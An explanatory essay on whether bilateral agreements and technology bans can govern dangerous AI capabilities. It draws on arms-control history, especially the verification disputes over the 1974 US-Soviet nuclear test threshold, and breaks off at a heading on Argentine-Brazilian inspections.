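# Bilateral agreements and technology bans as ways to govern dangerous AI capabilities

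## The instruments, the capabilities and the problem of monitoring

Bilateral agreements and technology bans are two ways governments limit technologies they consider dangerous. A bilateral agreement is an arrangement between two governments. A technology ban forbids states, firms or people to develop, possess, use or transfer something. Governments have used one or both to limit nuclear explosions, germ weapons, gases that destroy the ozone layer and the theft of trade secrets by hackers. More recently they have begun to apply them to artificial intelligence (AI), mainly by limiting sales of advanced chips. Global rules would reach further, but talks among many states tend to stall. A deal between two governments, or a ban that one imposes alone, can come sooner.

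Under almost every such rule, a state will hold back only if it can tell whether its rival is holding back too. But the rival may have good reasons to oppose inspection even if it is complying.

### The instruments

Much of this counts as arms control. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) returns to the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's definition of arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that serve to make war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. This definition includes informal understandings as well as treaties.

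A bilateral agreement can be a treaty, which is binding under international law, or a political commitment, which is a government's public but legally non-binding promise. An example of the latter is the 2024 US–China statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Leaders can make a political commitment quickly and without asking a legislature, and their successors can drop it almost as easily.

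A multilateral regime is a set of rules open to many or all states. Often, the member states can change the rules only by consensus. The best-known example is probably the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

Bans differ in what they forbid, which determines how hard a breach is to detect. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left states free to make and store them. Battlefield use is harder to hide than a stockpile. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons but lets them produce the uranium or plutonium needed for a weapon, as long as inspectors can check what happens to it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went further and forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to keep any ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A ban on transfer,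 by contrast, usually lets the state that imposes it keep the technology.

A threshold limit permits an activity below a measured size and forbids it above that size. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 set such limits on the size of several classes of warship. The method requires a quantity that both sides can measure and that tracks the danger reasonably well.

An export control is a national rule that requires a government licence before items, software or know-how go to a foreign country or person. A government can adopt one alone, but it restricts only the exports that government can control. States with similar concerns therefore often coordinate their lists of controlled items, as the members of the Australia Group do for materials useful in chemical and biological weapons.

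Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is complying. Methods range from spies and satellites, which need no cooperation from the other side, to inspectors inside its factories.

### Dangerous capabilities and the trouble with software

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause large-scale harm. The usual examples are finding and exploiting flaws in software and helping someone make a biological weapon. The worry centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and whoever has the weights can run it. Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it took, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A rival without the weights can still copy some of a model's abilities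 by distillation, which means training a second model on the first model's answers. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, although since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.

Most weapons are physical objects that have to be built somewhere and leave traces when moved, whereas a model is a file that can be copied at almost no cost. A dangerous capability is also hard to separate from its legitimate uses, because a model that finds a software flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for the engineer who wants to patch it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) conclude in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar effect, because warships are large and look different from merchant ships. Governments that want to restrict a capability therefore tend to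 restrict something related to it, such as the chips, the weights, the list of permitted customers or the harmful act.

### Why talks among many states stall

Diplomats have spent longer on autonomous weapons than on almost any other military use of AI. These weapons can select and attack targets without human intervention, so the person who switches one on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Not all of them use AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, but AI can make their behaviour harder to predict.

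The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, according to the Associated Press in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The convention has produced no new weapons law in 30 years, according to a Guardian report that the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed in *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2021) described the previous review conference's decisions on autonomous weapons, made in December 2021, as missed opportunities. For 2026 the parties gave a group of government experts ten days to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. The experts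 agreed on elements but left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

The Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva in November 2026, was supposed to settle that. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed to start negotiating. On the first day Russia objected to the agenda, and then the United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, as NPR reported in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes how the wording was weakened in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). By his account, a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had a clear majority early in the week. By Friday it had become a "framework protocol", which nobody in the corridors could quite define, and during the night it became an instrument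 with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still included the verb "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three both had been removed, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The conference closed on Saturday 21 November with two more years of work for the expert group and a report due in 2028. The group may recommend a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as stressing that the path to a binding text is "still open". Løvold reads the same decision as leaving Russia and the United States a veto over every later step. These readings do not really conflict, because a binding text is still possible but any of the 128 parties can block it.

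The veto is only part of the explanation, because states use it when they have something to protect. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters text in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). EU diplomats also named Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey among those who resisted, according to Politico reporting summarised in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). A country that has staked its military plans on such weapons may give up a great deal under a ban, but it has the same single vote as a country that builds none and would give up little. Consensus also favours governments that are content with no agreement, because they have no reason to soften their positions. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened theirs in the last hours because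 they feared going home with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico.

Egel and Vaynman treat the choice between bilateral and multilateral agreements as a practical one. They note that each added party makes a compromise harder to find, and that even allies disagree about threats. Multilateral rules suit problems that could come from anywhere, when most states agree on the danger and complying would be easy for most of them. If the concern is what one particular state has or does, a bilateral deal is a better fit. Their example is the nuclear-powered cruise missile. As of 2021, only Russia was considering one, so it made little sense for the United States to seek a worldwide ban.

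Neither bilateral agreements nor bans suit autonomous weapons well. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told NPR that criminals and other private actors can easily buy or even build some of them, which is a reason for rules that apply everywhere. Bilateral talks would not have rescued the Geneva negotiations, because a two-party deal also needs unanimity. A meeting of Russia and the United States alone would have removed 126 vetoes but kept the two that did most to block agreement. China was open to a protocol, according to the Guardian. The majority can also write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did in 2008, but the largest military powers did not join that treaty.

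### Coe and Vaynman's model of cheating

States arm even when both sides would be better off agreeing not to. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why such agreements are so scarce, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let the other side in to inspect.

Their model has two states, A and B. B could arm. A would prefer that it didn't, and can respond with a costly action such as sanctions, an arms build-up of its own or an invasion. In each of a series of short periods, A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing, B decides whether to admit monitors, and B then secretly decides whether to invest in arms. If the investment succeeds, both states know immediately, and A has to offer B more from then on to keep the peace. If it fails, A may or may not notice the attempt, but A never detects cheating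 that didn't happen.

With no deal, B invests, and A either puts up with it or responds with counter-arming or war. In a deal, A rewards B with better offers for as long as A detects no arming. Coe and Vaynman start with a "closed" deal, in which B admits no inspectors and A relies on its own spies and satellites. Such a deal can exist if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

where

- δ, a number below 1, is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one;
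- λ is the chance that one period's investment in arms succeeds;
- τ is the chance, in one period, that A detects an investment that has failed so far;
- S is the surplus from cooperation, meaning everything there is to share over time minus what A and B would each get if the deal collapsed;
- k is what one period's investment costs B;
- W is what B could expect from a conflict once it has the new arms;
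- V is what B gets if A catches it and the punishment follows.

The right-hand side is B's temptation, the expected gain from a successful breakout minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the loss B can expect from trying. A can offer a reward of at most S, and B forfeits it if the investment works and everyone sees it (probability λ), or if it fails and A notices anyway (probability τ(1 − λ)).

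As an invented example, let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, S = 2 and k = 0.1, and let the gain from successful cheating, W − V, be 5. The temptation is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.35, and the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2 = 0.18 + 1.62τ. The deal holds only if 1.62τ is at least 0.17, so A needs at least about a 10.5% chance of catching B in each period. A gain of 6.5 raises the temptation to 0.485 and the required chance to about 19%. With a gain of 3, the deal holds without any monitoring.

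At a detection rate of 10.5%, a state that cheated period after period would finish arming before A caught it about half the time. It still complies because the reward it would give up by cheating is worth more to it than that chance of arming.

The necessary detection rate also depends on how fast cheating works and how much it costs. With the gain still at 5, doubling λ to 0.2, so that cheating works faster, raises the rate from 10.5% to about 31%. Leaving λ at 0.1 but making cheating free (k = 0) raises it to about 17%. Software seems hard to monitor and control because a copied model costs little, works as soon as someone runs it, and can't be photographed by satellite.

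If A cannot monitor B well enough on its own, B can admit inspectors and so raise τ. Here the model gives a result that the paper calls counterintuitive. If inspectors learned only whether B was arming, inspections could always make some deal possible without perfect monitoring, however great the temptation to cheat and however slow A's response.

An inspection to check that a base holds no forbidden missiles also shows the inspecting state how to attack the base. A deal that allows inspections must therefore give both the inspecting state, A, and the inspected state, B, enough to keep them in it, as well as make cheating detectable. No division of the benefits can do this if the total to be shared is less than what A could get by turning on B while B is exposed plus what B could get by ending inspections and arming openly. Detecting cheating requires a minimum amount of access, while B's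 security limits how much access it can safely allow. If the minimum exceeds that limit, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

The severity of the monitoring problem depends on what is being limited and what is near it. Inspectors could monitor a ban on producing nuclear bomb material without access to every site, because the plants are large, few and slow. A ban on turning that material into a warhead would need far more intrusive inspections, because a state could do this work quickly and on a small scale at many military bases, and pass it off as tests of ordinary explosives. Inspections also reveal less at civilian firms in a country with a free press than at army plants in a closed one.

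Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three historical cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow it. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany was weak, while Britain resisted them because they might expose its own weakness. The powers did manage to limit battleships, since spies could follow their construction from outside. During the Cold War, most US–Soviet agreements covered arms that each side could count for itself, and the two governments agreed to inspectors only where they judged the risk from disclosure to be mild.

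The Iraqi case is the most persuasive of these, since a state with nothing to hide behaved as the theory predicts and was invaded as a result. According to the paper, the arms races in its cases make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The figure covers all arming in settings where the trade-off was sometimes an obstacle, so it does not estimate how much arming the trade-off caused.

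### Which technologies states have managed to limit

Three episodes, however large, are few to generalize from. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make the same trade-off worse. They list 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with in the modern era and sort them along two dimensions.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's appearance, whether the route to a weapon differs from the route to a civilian product, how armies deploy it, and how quickly one use can be converted to the other. When distinguishability is low, an observer needs much more information to detect cheating. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. When integration is high, each inspection reveals more about matters the agreement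 doesn't cover. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks because the plant is separate from the rest of the army, but a drone factory has much in common with the rest of the industrial base, so inspecting it would reveal more.

Some technologies changed character over time, so the 24 yield 29 episodes.

| Type of technology | Episodes | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
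| Distinguishable, niche | 2 | long-range rockets since 1970; early space technology | agreements, with a wide choice of ways to check them |
| Indistinguishable, niche | 6 | nuclear technology; chemical technology | agreements in about half, with a narrow scope, inspections or both |
| Distinguishable, widely integrated | 16 | warships, aircraft, artillery | many agreements, checked by national intelligence or by restricted inspections |
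| Indistinguishable, widely integrated | 5 | cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970 | almost none; the exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last row the "dead zone". Rockets and satellites are their best evidence, because each moved from one row to another while the two superpowers stayed the same. In 1964 Washington and Moscow discussed a freeze on missiles. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked for extensive inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space launchers were on well-known open pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the first agreements to limit strategic arms followed.

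Space technology, by contrast, became harder to monitor as it developed. Early satellites had narrow purposes that intelligence analysts could identify. Later spacecraft could approach another satellite to repair it or to wreck it, and by then the economy also depended on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. At one point the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle included in the ban. The Americans said it was a civilian vehicle but could not work out how to prove it.

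The pattern is suggestive, but the dead zone contains only five episodes, and the study leaves out the balance of power and domestic politics to isolate the effect of technology. A state that wants to keep its lead may refuse a deal even if it could verify the other side's compliance.

AI is not among the 24 technologies. The list leaves out those that only support or improve other weapons, and Vaynman and Volpe think most of these would count as indistinguishable and widely integrated. Their conclusion nevertheless places AI in the dead zone. A military AI system will probably look like a civilian one to anyone who cannot read its code, and a government that lets foreigners read the code risks exposing everything else that runs on it. They suggest that states limit behaviour instead, and judge one another by how they use AI rather than by what AI they have. They concede that states would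 then detect a violation only after the harm.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas reaches a similar conclusion in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), where he judges that AI lacks many of the features that made coordinated bans on weapons possible. But the forecast by Vaynman and Volpe concerns military applications and the code behind them. A limit on the large data centres that train frontier models would be closer to a limit on plants that make bomb material, because both are big sites that are hard to hide. By the logic of their scheme, such a limit could fall into a category that is easier to control. That depends on what AI verification methods can detect and what sensitive information they would reveal.

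### Do bans last?

Even a ban that states can agree on and monitor may not hold for long. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, the writer Kevin Kelly looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the past 1,000 years and found about 40, counting only official injunctions by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture. A few lasted for centuries, including Ming China's ban on ocean-going exploration ships (three centuries) and a ban on silk reeling in Italy (two). Most were short, and Kelly finds that prohibitions have become shorter as technology has sped up. He argues that "prohibitions are in effect postponements", because what one country forbids goes on elsewhere and eventually comes back.

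Maas makes nearly the opposite case, using examples of technologies that never arrived or arrived late. States undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller's design for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, was never built. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, and worries about cost and risk ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas argues that restraint looks rarer than it was because people forget the weapons that states did not build.

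Both lists include Japan's ban on guns, but Kelly says it lasted a century and Maas says 250 years.

A larger flaw in Kelly's evidence is that the chart of how long bans last includes only bans that have ended, so the most durable ones are missing. The omission also produces some of the trend toward shorter bans. A ban from 1500 could have lasted 400 years and still be on the chart, while one from 1970 could be there only if it failed within a few decades. Recent bans would therefore look short-lived even if bans were lasting as long as they always had.

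Maas's list has the reverse problem, because it includes only cases picked for showing delay or restraint. It doesn't count the technologies that states wanted to stop and could not. Maas admits that motives are hard to recover. Some projects ended because they looked unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and others because of bureaucratic feuds. Dropping an unpromising project doesn't show that a state could give up a promising one. Maas also thinks the list is too short, since it can include only documented cases. That may well be true, but undocumented cases don't help distinguish caution from lack of interest.

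Both lack a denominator, the full set of technologies that governments seriously considered restricting. Vaynman and Volpe come closer, since they coded every technology on their list regardless of what happened to it. But their list includes only technologies with which states armed themselves, so it omits the weapons that nobody built, which are Maas's best cases.

Maas and Kelly disagree less about AI than they seem to. Maas says that past restraint came more easily where a technology took long to develop, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way, and where one institution controlled it or the public disliked it. Those features are weak or absent in AI. Maas keeps restraint only as a backup strategy. Kelly accepts that a delay can be worthwhile if a better substitute appears in the meantime. That may be the more useful test for a ban on a dangerous capability, because a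 few years could be enough to patch the software that a model can break into, but the delay would be worth little if nobody used it for patching.

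## The US–Soviet limit on the size of nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Each could detect a test in the air or the sea from far away, but a small underground explosion shakes the ground much like a small earthquake. In 1959, opponents of a ban showed that a country could, in theory, also muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large cavern (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*, 1987). The United States therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the source of suspicious tremors.

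The two sides spent years arguing over how many inspection visits to allow. In August 1960 Moscow offered three and Washington suggested 20, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962 to accept inspections again, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Washington came down to ten a year and then to seven. Moscow would not go above three, and by March 1963 the talks were deadlocked.

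The US government said it needed seven visits to deter hidden tests below five kilotons, but seven was not a technical minimum. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* noted at the time that better seismology had made the demand look unwarranted, and Kennedy's own officials disagreed about the right number, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Soviet complaint about spies was an early case of the transparency–security trade-off, and it applied to three visits as well as to seven.

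The negotiators removed the need for inspections by leaving out underground tests, and then took only 12 days in Moscow to agree on a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Both countries went on testing intensively underground.

### A threshold in place of a ban

By the early 1970s the two superpowers had nearly finished developing their largest warheads and had less need for very large tests. Roland Timerbaev, who represented the Soviet foreign ministry in the talks that followed, describes them in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007). The delegations wrote a treaty in about three weeks but left the size of the largest permitted explosion blank. The Soviet weapons agencies had wanted a sliding quota, with one or two tests a year above a megaton (1,000 kilotons) and more at lower sizes. The diplomats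 saw that this would need stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, so they settled on a single threshold.

At their Moscow summit, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, set the limit at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Accounts of how they chose that number differ. Timerbaev, who was not in the room, heard from an American official ten years later that the US military had wanted 600 and that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's secretary of state, had brought the figure down. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, Nixon proposed 100 and Kissinger raised it because the defence secretary would accept nothing below 150. They think the final number appealed because it would hardly disturb the US weapons programme. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored a limit of 75 just as easily.

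Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. The limit took effect at the end of March 1976, and both sides could test above it until then. Before then, the United States set off prototypes of new warheads with two to seven times the permitted yield. The director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory later told the Senate that these tests had supplied the data for the MX and Trident II missile warheads.

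A gap in the treaty caused the delay. The Soviet Union also used nuclear explosions for civil engineering, for example to make underground gas stores, and a device built for that purpose is essentially the same as a weapon. A second treaty, signed on 28 May 1976 after a year and a half of negotiation, therefore applied the 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion. It allowed group explosions of up to 1,500 kilotons in total, but only if observers from the other side could check that each explosion in the group stayed within 150 kilotons. The two governments never found a way to tell a peaceful explosion from a military one by examining it, so they counted any explosion at a test site as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful.

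Neither treaty entered into force until December 1990, although both governments said they were complying from 1976 on. President Carter shelved them to pursue a complete ban. President Reagan, who opposed further limits on testing, said the Soviet Union's compliance could not be verified. The original protocol would have made verification easier by requiring each side to share the geology of its test sites and the yields of two past explosions in each distinct area, but only upon ratification. The Senate hesitated to ratify because it doubted the yield measurements, which stayed poor partly because this data had not been exchanged.

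### How seismologists estimate a yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists convert the wave they record into a magnitude with the formula

m = log₁₀(A/T) + C

where A is the largest movement of the ground in the first few seconds, in nanometres, T is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and C corrects for the distance to the explosion. They average the results from many stations. Then they convert the magnitude into a yield with a second formula, which they derive from past explosions of known size.

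For the United States, most of those past explosions had taken place in Nevada, where the deep rock is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies above older, colder rock that transmits the wave well. American scientists had a warning of this difference in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion they had set off in Alaska.

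Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site, with the yield Y in kilotons:

- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y
- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

A Soviet test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ 150 = 6.082. An analyst who assumes the explosion was in Nevada would calculate log₁₀ Y = (6.082 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.669, which is a yield of about 467 kilotons. The legal test would therefore look like a violation, at about three times the limit.

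The remedy is to subtract a "bias correction" from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula. The result depends heavily on its size:

| Correction subtracted | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| none | 467 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 264 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 173 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 130 kilotons |

These coefficients partly reflect research done after the dispute, and the US government kept its own constants secret. The table therefore shows the size of the problem rather than the figures officials saw.

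The measurements also had a random error, which US officials in the 1970s put at a factor of two. This meant that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Analysts can reduce this error by combining independent measurements. If each has an uncertainty factor of K, combining Z of them gives a factor of K^(1/√Z), so three methods with a factor of two each give a combined factor of about 1.5.

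Averaging also makes repeated cheating easier to detect. If a state ran ten tests at 200 kilotons, the average reading would have an uncertainty factor of about 1.25, or a range of roughly 160 to 250 kilotons, which would reveal the violation. However, averaging can't remove the error from a wrong bias correction, because that error shifts every reading in the same direction.

### The accusations of cheating

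As soon as the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring service began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the service's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended only about half the value the data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives the official correction as 0.2, when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4. With a correction of 0.2, a legal test could look like one of 264 kilotons, as the table shows.

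From 1981 the US government repeatedly and publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Defence Department witnesses also told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have had a yield as high as 300. Van der Vink and Paine show that this misused the statistics. A government that cheated with a 300-kiloton test had about one chance in 40 that it would register as 150 or less, and the same chance that it would register as 600 or more, with no way to control the error.

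The suspicion also rested on the growth of the largest explosions in Kazakhstan, from about magnitude 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 a few years later. This could mean that the Soviet Union had obeyed the limit at first and then stopped. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, by the Office of Technology Assessment (1988), a research agency of the US Congress, gave other explanations. The Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, and the sizes of explosions in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern before the treaty. Moscow had also offered to let Americans measure a test at the site. A country that was cheating would have been unlikely to make that offer, because a known yield would have allowed the Americans to recalculate the size of every earlier explosion.

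Seismologists could check the P-wave estimates against Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared the two for 33 Soviet tests. Without a correction, the yields estimated from P waves were three to four times as large as those from Rayleigh waves. The two estimates agreed after a correction of 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. Even then, five large tests averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh suspected that some unexplained seismological detail was the cause, and saw no technical advantage to the Soviet Union in testing at 175 kilotons rather than 150.

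In a separate calculation reported by the Office of Technology Assessment, the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged about 153 kilotons from P waves alone and 150 when surface waves were added. With a correction lower than the 0.35 used in that calculation, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, as did about as many American tests measured the same way. Such readings are normal when a state tests right up to the limit, since about half of all explosions at exactly 150 kilotons will register slightly above it. The agency concluded that the overall pattern was consistent with compliance.

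Seismologists could not rule out an occasional test slightly over the limit, but the two governments had agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. The evidence did not support a charge of large or regular cheating. Livermore reached the same conclusion in its own statistical studies, which is especially credible because the weapons laboratories were among the leading opponents of further test limits.

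### The experiment of 1988

Reagan wanted to replace distant seismic readings with a method called CORRTEX, which measures an explosion from close by. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, seismology could be equally accurate if the two sides calibrated the Soviet site with explosions of known yield. After that, they would not need intrusive measurements at every test.

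In the Joint Verification Experiment, in August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its test site. The American explosion in Nevada came first, and CORRTEX measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations, using the method the US government called unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, below the limit. Timerbaev gives a third figure, 180 kilotons, from a 2005 interview with the scientist who led the Soviet side. US officials said at the time that the test was clearly below the threshold. Van der Vink and Paine note that even if it was, the CORRTEX readings were within the method's stated margin of error.

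The experiment showed that both governments would let foreigners put instruments beside a live nuclear device. It also gave American analysts an independent measurement of a Soviet explosion's yield, which they could use to check the bias correction directly. But the US government refused to publish the data, so outside scientists could not use them to settle the argument over earlier tests. In February 1990 President George H. W. Bush's administration stopped calling violations "likely" but did not withdraw the accusation, saying only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

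New protocols followed in June 1990. They allow CORRTEX-type measurements and seismic monitoring of tests planned above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection of those above 35, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017). The Senate consented unanimously in September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test seven weeks earlier, on 24 October, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet explosion under the treaty.

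Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute was largely a way to hold off a complete test ban. CORRTEX cannot detect secret tests, because someone has to install its cable beforehand. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that people in government who wanted to slow new limits saw this as an advantage. The Reagan administration also rejected a plan for 12 seismic stations inside the Soviet Union while complaining that it had no data from there. Paine was not a neutral observer, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own stations in Kazakhstan.

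The administration's one good argument was that the 1974 protocol gave neither side a way to check the calibration yields that the other reported, so false figures could have concealed cheating. That justified measuring a few explosions on site, but it did not justify treating seismology as inadequate once those measurements existed.

### What the limit did not stop

Between 1976 and 1990 the United States carried out about 220 underground tests and the Soviet Union about 278. Much of this testing was for new warheads. In 1987, von Hippel and colleagues called the development of new weapons the main purpose of underground testing. In 1985, an official at the Los Alamos laboratory told Congress that continued testing would support warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding, warheads that manoeuvre to avoid defences, and weapons that disable mobile targets with microwaves.

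The 150-kiloton limit hindered very little of this because the part of a modern warhead that designers most need to test can be tested well below it. That part, the primary, explodes by nuclear fission and ignites a much more powerful second stage. Von Hippel and colleagues calculate that a primary can work efficiently at about ten kilotons. A US defence official quoted by Evernden and Marsh explained that designers could test the primary alone, or with a weakened second stage, and still have reasonable confidence in the full weapon. More accurate missiles had also reduced the need for very large warheads.

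A much lower limit would have hindered weapon designers more but been harder to monitor. Seismic stations abroad were enough to monitor the 150-kiloton limit. By 1987, experts broadly agreed that 25 to 30 stations in each country could reliably detect even muffled explosions down to a few kilotons. Advocates of limits on training compute cite the treaty as a precedent, and it showed that rivals can keep to a measured threshold for years without trusting each other. But its negotiators chose a threshold so high that weapons development could continue beneath it.

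The treaty's more lasting effect was on inspection. Some of its methods became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would ban all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force.

### How bilateral nuclear treaties end

The threshold treaty was still legally in force when Timerbaev wrote in 2007, but neither country was testing any more, so they gave up almost nothing by staying in it. Both have been less willing to keep treaties that constrained weapons they wanted.

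The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles, so that neither side could strike first and then shoot down the missiles fired in retaliation. Either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. It left because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, which had never been parties to the treaty, and not because Russia had cheated. A day after the withdrawal, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles.

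The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in a dispute over compliance. The two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and on-site inspections ended on schedule in 2001. Starting in 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The United States withdrew in August 2019. American officials also objected that China, which had never joined, was free to build missiles the treaty barred the United States from having.

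New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for up to 18 inspections a year. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would stay within the limits. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and had still not resumed when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

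## Mutual nuclear inspections between Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil kept inspecting each other's nuclear sites during the COVID-19 pandemic, which stopped the American and Russian inspections. They carried out 114 inspections in 2020, according to *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022). The inspectors work for the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which the two governments created in 1991. It is still the only nuclear inspection agency run by just two countries.

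### Two programmes outside the treaty

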